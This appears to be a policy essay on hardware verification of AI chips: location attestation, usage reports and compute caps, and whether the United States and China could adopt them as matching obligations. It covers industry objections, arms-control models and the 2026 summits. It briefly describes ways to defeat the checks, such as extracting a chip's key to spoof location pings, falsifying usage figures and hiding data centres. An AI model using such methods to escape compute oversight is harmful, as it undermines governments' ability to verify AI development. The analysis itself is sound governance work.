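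Nvidia announced that software in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring large groups of GPUs, and stressed that the chips contain no tracking hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, is now free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says a program on the customer's server sends figures on power, temperature and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud service. It also collects signed firmware measurements from Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not from the older Hopper chips.

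This is already a crude form of usage reporting to Nvidia and its customers. It would not be good enough for an arms-control agreement, because an owner with a government's help could probably falsify the utilisation figures. The chip signs the firmware measurements, but ordinary software on the owner's machine gathers the utilisation figures.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The Commerce Department will then be able to audit the identity and location of their chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) notes that the announcement came in the week that chief executive Jensen Huang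 was due to testify before Congress. The requirement is company policy, not law, but it makes it hard to defend calling location checks "potentially infeasible".

The industry's claim that these features are untested is easier to defend. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its private key and put it in another machine near the server. That machine would answer the location-check pings while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics, but they have tested this only on a small scale.

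Even a perfect ping would leave gaps. Avellar and Grunewald note that it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that a server in Singapore might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and its location doesn't show which. In a March 2026 letter published by Sen. Tom Cotton's office, the bill's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof."

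These weaknesses matter much more in a deal between two states, because a government is far better equipped than a smuggler to extract keys. The ping would also be less useful. The CAIS Action Fund says it can place a chip to within about 50 miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China. American officials would already know that most Huawei chips are in China. They would want to know whether a chip was in a declared data centre or an undeclared one across town, and the ping isn't precise enough to show that. Even 50-mile precision would probably require each country to host the other's timing servers.

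Including Chinese chips would also require more engineering. Nvidia's software runs on Nvidia's hardware, so Huawei and every other Chinese designer would need its own version, and someone would have to test them all. The industry's request for a feasibility review therefore seems more reasonable for a matching deal than for the bill that prompted it. Legislators have partly met that request even for the bill, since a June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms and their costs.

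### Cost and delay

Neuffer also called the proposed features complex and costly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects them to need extra components, more electricity and some processing time, and argues that even a slight slowdown matters across a large number of chips. Timing is another complaint. Transformer reported that the original bill allowed 180 days for implementation, but that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. The version Rehman quotes allows a year.

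The costs of location checks alone look small. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher figure to the same institute for 100 to 500 timing servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, although using existing cloud servers could lower the second. Either would be tiny for Nvidia, which earned $17 billion from China alone in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

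Nvidia also doubts that the checks would achieve much. In October 2026 it called the smuggling of its chips "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has at home, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Other estimates suggest that smuggling matters much more. The CAIS Action Fund cites 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. ASF and GeoComply cite a CNAS estimate that smuggled chips could account for 40% of China's capacity for training AI models at the top of the range. The research group C4ADS (2026) mapped routes that were still bringing restricted Nvidia chips into China in September.

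This dispute would matter much less in a two-sided deal, because catching smugglers would no longer be the main purpose of the features. Nvidia's remark supports covering Chinese chips too, because if most of China's computing power is domestic, conditions on exported Nvidia chips can't govern it.

The cost objection is stronger against usage reports and caps, which may need new hardware to be reliable, than against location checks, which may need only a software update. Aarne and Petrie's illustration implies a cost of $1,500 a chip for FlexHEG security hardware. At that price, equipping a million chips would cost $1.5 billion, over a hundred times the highest estimate of the timing servers' annual cost.

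If Huawei had to pay similar costs, Nvidia would be less likely to lose sales to it, but American data centres would still pay for the mandated features. A late product also does less commercial damage when a competitor's is late for the same reason, provided both industries finish at about the same time.

### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

Neuffer warned that rushed mandates could undermine global trust in American chips. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include chip and cloud companies, made the argument at more length before a committee vote in March 2026. In the DQIndia article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as tracking-free, forcing foreign governments to choose between faster American technology and a Chinese alternative that seemed more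 private.

Flynn accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify chip locations, and he calls foreign fears about American technology unfounded. But he worries that a government mandate would make American chips look like an extension of Washington. He is especially concerned by the bill's mention of "workload verification methods," which could mean reporting to the American government what customers' chips are doing.

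The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite effect. If Washington can't tell where chips go, it has to block sales to countries where smuggling is common, which gives those countries a reason to buy Chinese chips. With location checks, it could allow more exports. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also argued in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. The tracking companies have relevant expertise, but a law that requires tracking could also bring them customers.

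All of them have little evidence for their predictions about how foreign buyers will behave. Nvidia's new rule for overseas neoclouds may soon provide some, since those companies can now accept the checks or look for another supplier.

Flynn's objection would be much weaker if Chinese chips carried the same feature, because Huawei could hardly advertise its chips as tracking-free. But the effect depends on how negotiators word the obligation. If each country applied it only to data centres in its own territory, Huawei could fit the feature to chips for use in China and sell chips without it in Malaysia or the Gulf. Nvidia could do the same, and competition abroad would stay roughly as it is now.

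The worst outcome for Nvidia would be a matching deal that covered data centres at home while the Chip Security Act still applied to American exports. Customers abroad could then choose between American chips with tracking and Chinese chips without it, which is what ITI fears. Negotiators could avoid this by placing the duty on the company that designs the chip, wherever the chip ends up. Still, some buyers might dislike a feature that reports to two governments even more than one that reports to Washington. They could turn to suppliers in other countries unless those countries joined the deal.

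### Chip sellers and hyperscalers

Chip companies' interests in mandated features differ. Nvidia and AMD sell most of their chips to other companies, which may resell them, but a hyperscaler that designs its own chips can keep them in its own buildings. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale, while Google was already tracking the location of its in-house AI chips for security, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations.

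An early draft of the Chip Security Act would have suited companies in Google's position. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let an American-headquartered company periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, instead of relying on pings, if it kept continuous and secure control of them. That might mean little more than paperwork for a hyperscaler with data centres abroad, but Nvidia can't give the same assurance about chips it has sold.

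AI developers have interests of their own, and trade associations don't represent all of them. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic quit ITI in September 2026 in a national-security dispute over chips.

A matching deal would probably shift more of the burden from the sellers to the hyperscalers. Self-certification would not be enough, because Beijing would have no more reason to accept Google's word about its chips than Washington would have to accept Alibaba's. The duties would also fall on data centres in the United States, which the export bill and Nvidia's rule for foreign neoclouds mostly do not cover. The hyperscalers might have to reveal how much computing they do and when, admit foreign inspectors, and work within a cap. Flynn's worry about reporting on customers' work would also apply to the hyperscalers' domestic business.

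Nvidia would face redesign costs, and a tight cap could reduce its sales. But if the features could only be used for verification, and Huawei's chips had to carry them everywhere, two of Nvidia's main objections would be much weaker. The strongest resistance in Washington might then come from Nvidia's largest customers.

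## The national-security case for leaving American chips unbound

Many China hawks in Washington don't object to chip features as long as they go on exported chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the Chip Security Act's location checks. The hawks object to a matching deal because it would also cover chips inside the United States, including some that do military and intelligence work, and Beijing would see at least some of the results. Their security objections concern exposure of secrets, sabotage, loss of the American lead, and Chinese cheating, and come mostly from older arguments about arms control and newer ones about AI talks with China.

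### Exposure of secrets

If a data centre in Virginia ran models for an intelligence agency, a report of its computing use might reveal when a project began and how large it was. Even a list of sites could help a military planner. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could use a rival's declarations of chip ownership to pick targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider declarations of chip use far more sensitive, because these would contain developers' models and algorithms.

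Arms control faced this problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states keep arming when a deal to limit weapons would leave both sides better off, is incomplete. A state could remove that fear by letting the other side look everywhere, but states refuse because an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it.

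In one arms-control model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learned than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

The floor depends on what a cheater could gain and lose. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors spot a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. The model assumes that everyone notices a success at once, so the other side finds out with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Suppose discovery costs the cheater up to *S*, success brings a gain of *G*, and the programme costs *k*. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as

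[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

With invented values of λ = 0.1, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, monitors need at least a 44% chance of detecting the programme in each period if success is worth 60, and 89% if it is worth 100. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could bring a decisive advantage should therefore want very intrusive monitoring. The required chance may be even higher for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model without anyone noticing that the programme had succeeded.

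How much inspection a state will accept depends on what other secrets lie near the thing being inspected. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and an office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had already suspended its programmes by 1996. If Washington kept inspectors out of a classified data centre for good reasons, Beijing could wrongly conclude that it was hiding a violation.

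Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply this reasoning to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply each technology is embedded in a country's other activities. Agreements have almost always failed where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors need to see a great deal and each inspection reveals things unrelated to the agreement. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone."

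That conclusion applies better to agreements on how armies use AI than to a limit on training runs. An inspector who only has to count computing operations doesn't need to know whether a model is military or civilian. But military and civilian work use the same kinds of chips, so an inspection could still reveal other information.

The best reply is to replace human inspectors with software that reveals only a total or a pass-or-fail result. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that both governments could examine every byte of the checking program before running it on private data. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers everything they see, the program can be made unable to store or send anything except the agreed answer. The AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated a check of this kind. Aarne and Petrie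 (2025) suggest in the third FlexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that even a military data centre could take part while disconnected from outside networks, releasing only brief signed statements of compliance.

Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't trust it to protect state secrets from an attacker as capable as the United States or China. He proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The chips doing the original work would record cryptographic fingerprints of it, and the owner would later bring the matching data to the neutral site, where agreed programs would check it. The Pentagon would probably find it hard to accept taking classified data into a building that Chinese officials helped to guard.

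Reports that reveal so little also provide less assurance. A total can show that a training run stayed under a limit, but not what the model was for, and answering a doubtful verifier's follow-up questions would reveal more. American and Soviet negotiators accepted a similar loss of assurance in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments understood that Moscow could still hide some violations.

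### Exempting classified facilities

Negotiators could also leave military and intelligence computing out of the deal. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors visiting the data centres don't see the installations, and think governments could do this within one or two years. This separation would make an exemption easier to define. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses, and call the resulting conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

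An exemption weakens assurance most when the agreement sets a low cap. Suppose each country could keep 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 outside the deal. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so at 40% of that speed the exempt chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is more than ten times the cap of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for a training run, so either military could exceed the cap without violating the agreement. Under the cap of 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*, the same chips could reach only about an eighth of the limit in a year.

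A small exemption for a fixed number of chips might therefore work with a high cap, if each side could confirm the number. An unlimited exemption would let both governments move the forbidden work to military sites. Aarne and Petrie warn that a race could continue in secret at any site that is not checked.

Petrie and colleagues propose a partial safeguard in which chips in civilian data centres could block the release of a powerful model to any device not on an approved list. This would stop either military from quietly taking over models trained under the agreement, but not from training its own. It also requires chips that can block work, which raises the next objection.

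### Sabotage

A function that could stop American chips would be most useful to China when the United States most needed those chips. If the armed forces came to rely on AI for planning and logistics, and their chips needed licences from a joint body, China could stop the chips during a war scare by refusing to renew the licences, without hacking anything.

Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to preserve the balance of power, including a system in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding licences. They don't expect governments to do this regularly, but they think the threat would help the country that was behind negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. An American official who expects the United States to stay ahead therefore has a good reason to reject the system.

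The obvious reply is to leave out the shut-off, as a verification-based agreement would. Exempting military chips instead would keep the shut-off out of the most sensitive systems, but commercial data centres would still be vulnerable.

Without a shut-off, a government can respond to a violation only after it has begun and can do little about missing chips. If China reported that 5,000 accelerators had been stolen, the chips might really be gone, or they might be running in a secret data centre. If the chips needed licences to keep running, American officials could ask for proof that nobody was renewing those licences. Without licences, officials would have to rely on China's word and their own intelligence agencies.

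Some compromises are possible, but they help more against thieves than against cheating by governments. Each government could license only the chips on its own territory, which would remove the foreign veto. This would do little to reassure Beijing if it suspected Washington itself of cheating. Aarne and Petrie also suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. The United States could then always keep its own chips running, but so could China, including any it had falsely reported stolen.

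### Giving up the lead

Chris McGuire's essay *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, gives the fullest argument against bargaining now. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms-control policy towards Russia. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

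McGuire accepts that the two countries share some interests, such as keeping terrorists from using an AI model to develop a biological weapon, and he thinks preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he believes Beijing worries much more about falling further behind. By his estimate China trails by eight months, a gap its leaders think they can close, so they are very unlikely to accept limits that would stop them. He argues that they treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. At the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

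McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope it behaved well. It could wait for a crisis frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities. The Cuban Missile Crisis had that effect on American and Soviet leaders, who signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. Or it could apply "maximum pressure," which he considers the only responsible choice. He would close the gaps that let Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle them, rent them through the cloud, or make their own with American equipment. He thinks this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

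A China that far behind would fear what American AI could do to it. McGuire expects it would then welcome negotiations that put even modest constraints on American AI. It would have little leverage, but it would be more likely to keep its promises, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. Until then, he would allow dialogue only if it dealt with safety and left out export controls.

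Although his essay is about AI agreements in general rather than chip features, it clearly rules out a matching deal now, but not American constraints later. He disagrees with the designers of two-sided regimes largely about timing and about how weak China should be when the real bargaining starts.

### Would pressure lead to a deal?

Export controls might not widen the American lead as much as McGuire expects. Mallaby, who debated him on the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, put the gap at three to six months and argued that how quickly companies put AI to use may matter more than a gap of that size. McGuire replied that no advantage in deployment could make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months. But chip controls alone wouldn't stop distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. McGuire conceded that Chinese developers can do this with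 American models, and that it helps them more as those models improve.

Even if the gap grew, China might not respond by negotiating. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong country that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. They also think a lagging country may prefer to push for limits early, before its bargaining position gets worse. McGuire could answer that Beijing still hopes to catch up, so it isn't pushing for limits. But by the time it lost that hope, it would have little to offer in return for American restraint.

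The weakest step is the assumption that Washington would still want a deal. On the podcast, McGuire said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China and make this its enduring policy. A government with that goal would seem to have little reason to limit its own AI just as the policy was working, and Chinese officials would also doubt that it would do so.

A rough calculation, along the lines of Aarne and Petrie's model, suggests that as America's lead grew, Washington would have to see more danger before it accepted limits. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and places no value on losing or on a catastrophe that ruins both countries. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe and *p* is the chance of winning if there isn't one, racing is worth 1.5 × *p* × (1 − *c*). If limits would remove the danger and preserve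 the balance, they are worth 1. With even odds of winning, the government should prefer limits however small the danger. With a 75% chance of winning, it should prefer them only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%, and with a 90% chance, only above about 26%.

A long lead leaves more time for caution, since a three-month pause for safety testing would use up over a third of an eight-month lead but only an eighth of a 24-month one. A lead over China gives no protection, however, if the danger comes from America's own models, or from terrorists who get hold of them.

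A leading country may want some agreements for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued several aims, including stability and advantage, when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Aarne and Petrie expect a country that is ahead in AI to prefer a "sovereignty guarantee," such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine others' nuclear deterrents, which could let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. Washington may accept such a modest constraint, but verifying it could eventually mean monitoring a rival's entire research system. A cap on training runs would be much easier to verify.

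McGuire's eventual deal would also need a way for Beijing to check a limit on American AI, which he doesn't discuss. Better American AI might help Washington catch China cheating, but Beijing would still need evidence from American data centres. The chip features could take years to build, so a government that followed McGuire's plan and wanted a deal at the end would have a reason to start developing them now.

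Mallaby's larger complaint is that Washington may need Chinese help to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and Beijing has little reason to provide it while the United States is trying to cut off its chips. McGuire considers joint management with China "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. But an agreement may be possible without pressure or disaster. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible.

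### Cheating

The last fear is that China would secretly break the rules while the United States complied. An American company that hid a large data centre would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees, while a Chinese state project might face much less scrutiny. McGuire says any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

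The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, puts some of the blame on Washington. It argues that American officials are so keen to protect negotiations that they avoid confronting violations and keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, better evidence of cheating wouldn't be enough to make them respond.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the fear of cheating is hard to resolve largely because the monitoring needed to catch it could expose other military secrets. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could make it as intrusive as necessary and reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The United States may have less to lose from inspections than China does. In their account, inspectors pose less risk to a country where a free press already reports on its affairs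 and civilian companies run the sites, as they do for most American AI computing, than to a closed state. Beijing might therefore resist the inspections that Washington would need in order to trust it.

A verification-based agreement would let Washington drop its own limits once it detected cheating, but only if officials were willing to act, which the think tank doubts. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence that stop short of leaving a deal. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate a site, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary pause at some clusters, or impose partial penalties. Negotiators could attach deadlines to these steps so that doing nothing was no longer the easiest choice. But a cheater could keep working while the steps were being carried out.

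An article in War on the Rocks argues that arms control is possible even in tense periods, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Some violations of a chip agreement would matter little. A few hundred hidden accelerators couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but they might be enough to run a stolen one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even small-scale use of a frontier model may be dangerous, and that many of their methods could miss it.

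Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on how others use AI instead of limiting what they possess. Governments could then observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology, but they could respond only after the damage was done. Cheating is also less worrying when neither side would gain from it. On the podcast, McGuire recalled that the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. Both governments wanted to keep the weapons from being stolen, even as they competed on almost everything else.

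## The case for parallel safety steps without a bargain

Coded locks on nuclear weapons needed no bargain, because Washington and Moscow each wanted their own weapons locked whatever the other did. Some China specialists in Washington want AI safety to work similarly for now. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now," so he wants each government to reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, and the two to compare methods.

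Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander take a stricter position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution essay. They want official talks to be an exchange of technical knowledge in which neither side gives anything up. Neither essay discusses features on chips. But if their argument is right, a deal that puts obligations on American chips in return for the same obligations on Chinese chips is the wrong thing to ask for, at least at this stage.

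### Duties that don't depend on each other

Suppose a safety measure brings the country that adopts it a benefit *b* and a loss *c*, including any ground it loses in the AI race. The country also gains *r* if its rival adopts the same measure. Without a deal, a government adopts the measure if *b* > *c*. A matching deal can also secure measures for which *b* < *c* < *b* + *r*, because each side accepts a net loss from its own measure in return for the other side adopting it too.

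With invented values of *b* = 3, *c* = 5 and *r* = 4, each government loses 2 by acting alone and gains 2 if both act. But a government would gain 4 by secretly cheating while its rival complied, so a matching deal needs proof of compliance. Parallel steps don't need that proof, because a government has no reason to cheat on something it wants to do anyway.

The exchange Sheehan has in mind would cover new threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. MacCarthy and Schonander would add cyberattacks and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, but Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing. A test for a dangerous ability can also help somebody build that ability, so Sheehan would favour techniques that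 mostly add safety, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

He doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, American officials can't just believe them, but a detailed conversation often shows whether they have thought hard about it. That gives Washington some confidence in Beijing's understanding of the problem, though not in its intentions.

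Both essays reject loosening chip export controls in exchange for safety work. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve hard problems, and that a government won't do it well as a half-hearted concession. If looser export controls are all that Chinese officials want, he would walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and add that Washington shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese models either. They side with McGuire on keeping export controls out of the talks, but criticise his hope for eventual constraints on both countries.

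These objections don't all apply to matching obligations. Sheehan's warning is mainly about a one-sided inducement, and he would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. But MacCarthy and Schonander also rule out adopting a measure "only because the other side agrees to do it as well," which is the definition of a matching obligation.

MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already intended to follow that policy. They say the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

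### What the three summits of 2026 produced

Interest in official talks revived in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Beijing presented it as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement by June, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

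Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more on AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same three items but calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term.

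The two leaders' own remarks were further apart. Xi said their countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control." Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is." The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said the dialogue there would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition." The same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation of superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree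 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without involving a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports only that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

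Chip features, usage reporting and caps on computing power do not appear in the Chinese list from September, the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, or the AI passage of the White House's September fact sheet. In Beijing, the two sides reportedly agreed only to talk. The American account of Shenzhen comes from interviews, and the published reports of those interviews don't mention such measures either. Chips came up as a trade dispute, which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described as unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

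### Do the talks support the argument?

After three summits, the two governments have a dialogue, an incident channel and some broad statements about human control. This is roughly what we would expect under the parallel approach. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan said the November round could usefully produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments had agreed on the channel in principle, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

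The talks are weaker evidence that binding commitments are out of reach, because no one has formally proposed matching duties on chips and so neither government has had to refuse them. Both say they want a relationship based on reciprocity. The White House used the word in May in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and in September a Chinese spokesperson called the AI dialogue integral to such a relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

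The United States and China have also negotiated matching trade concessions, with tariff cuts planned for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. But those goods are non-sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations, and the two sides still hadn't made the cuts final after Shenzhen. Matching inspections of data centres, which are more sensitive, could take much longer.

This year's events give mixed support to the advice to keep safety separate from trade. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent has led on both subjects. This makes it easy for either government to link them. But on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the leaders still met three days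 later and discussed AI. So safety talks can continue during a dispute over chips, at least when they require very little of either side.

Asia Society puts more weight on a bureaucratic obstacle, the "expertise-authority gap." The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the American government, has no power to stop a release, while the agencies with more power know less about evaluating models. Beijing has a similar problem. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a mixture of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single treaty. A chip deal would face the same problem, because each country would need an office with the expertise to judge the other's attestation reports and the authority to act on them.

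### What parallel steps leave out

Parallel action suits some of the proposed duties much better than others. A government has its own reasons to want attestation, which can help it find stolen chips or altered firmware. It may also want usage reports to know who is training large models on its territory. A tight cap, however, may do a country more harm than good unless its rival adopts one too.

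Trump resisted guardrails at the summits because he wants to preserve the American lead, so an appeal to American self-interest is unlikely to win him over to a cap. A narrower lead makes him even harder to persuade, because the US would give up more by slowing down alone. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that top Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

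Each government would also learn little about the other's chips from the exchanges. Sheehan worries that without information, leaders will assume the other side is racing recklessly. Talks may correct that assumption if it rests on ignorance of the other country's rules, but they can't show whether a laboratory that understands the risks is training a forbidden model anyway. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Discussions of testing methods won't provide that data if it includes how each country uses its computing power.

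Sheehan's argument about half-hearted concessions is also weaker for hardware than for research. Officials who don't care about safety will probably run poor tests of a model, but a chip with a sound key signs its report correctly whatever its owner thinks of the agreement. An unwilling government would still look for ways around the device, so the device would need to be hard to cheat, as it would under a matching deal.

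The most serious problem with parallel steps is timing. Sheehan acknowledges that they might prove insufficient, in which case governments "will need to adapt quickly." Governments could change a policy or call a summit within weeks, but the hardware would still be years away if they hadn't already started on it.

### Could two domestic standards become one deal?

The United States and China could prepare the hardware without a bargain, because neither country's rules would depend on the other's. Each could require new data-centre chips to carry a key installed at the factory and to answer attestation requests from its own regulator. Washington might do this to stop smuggling, and Beijing to keep tampered firmware out of critical sectors.

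If the two governments later wanted a joint agreement, they could start by exchanging the public keys that certify each maker's chips, along with lists of revoked certificates. Each could then check the other's signatures. They would also have to agree on what a report contains and how a foreign verifier requests one. Different file formats would be inconvenient, but a verifier could support both.

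Any two-sided deal would also need firmware reviews, factory inspections and a credible count of the other side's chips, all of which are much harder than the earlier steps. Unlike a domestic standard, a treaty has to work even if the regulator is helping the cheater. Joining the two countries' standards would therefore reuse the keys and the software but bring back most of the negotiations that parallel steps avoid.

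The keys are still worth having early. Makers can often add a new report in a firmware update, but they can't easily give an installed chip a trustworthy hardware identity. Each year that chips are made without one adds to the number that a later deal would have to cover in some other way.

American and Chinese rules are not yet close to complementing each other. Even if Beijing made a hardware-rooted certificate mandatory and Congress passed the Chip Security Act, the combined rules would cover Chinese chips in China and American chips overseas, but not data centres in the United States, where Beijing would most want evidence.

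MacCarthy and Schonander allow for red lines and limits on releasing models "eventually," after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Chan suggests starting with selective sharing about incidents and expanding it gradually. Neither approach includes a point at which sharing becomes an obligation. Acting early would also change what each side has left to offer. If American chips already carried attestation for domestic reasons, Washington would lose little by promising to keep it, so the promise would be a weak concession to Beijing, which would gain much more from access to the attestation reports.

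## What Beijing has asked for and what it distrusts

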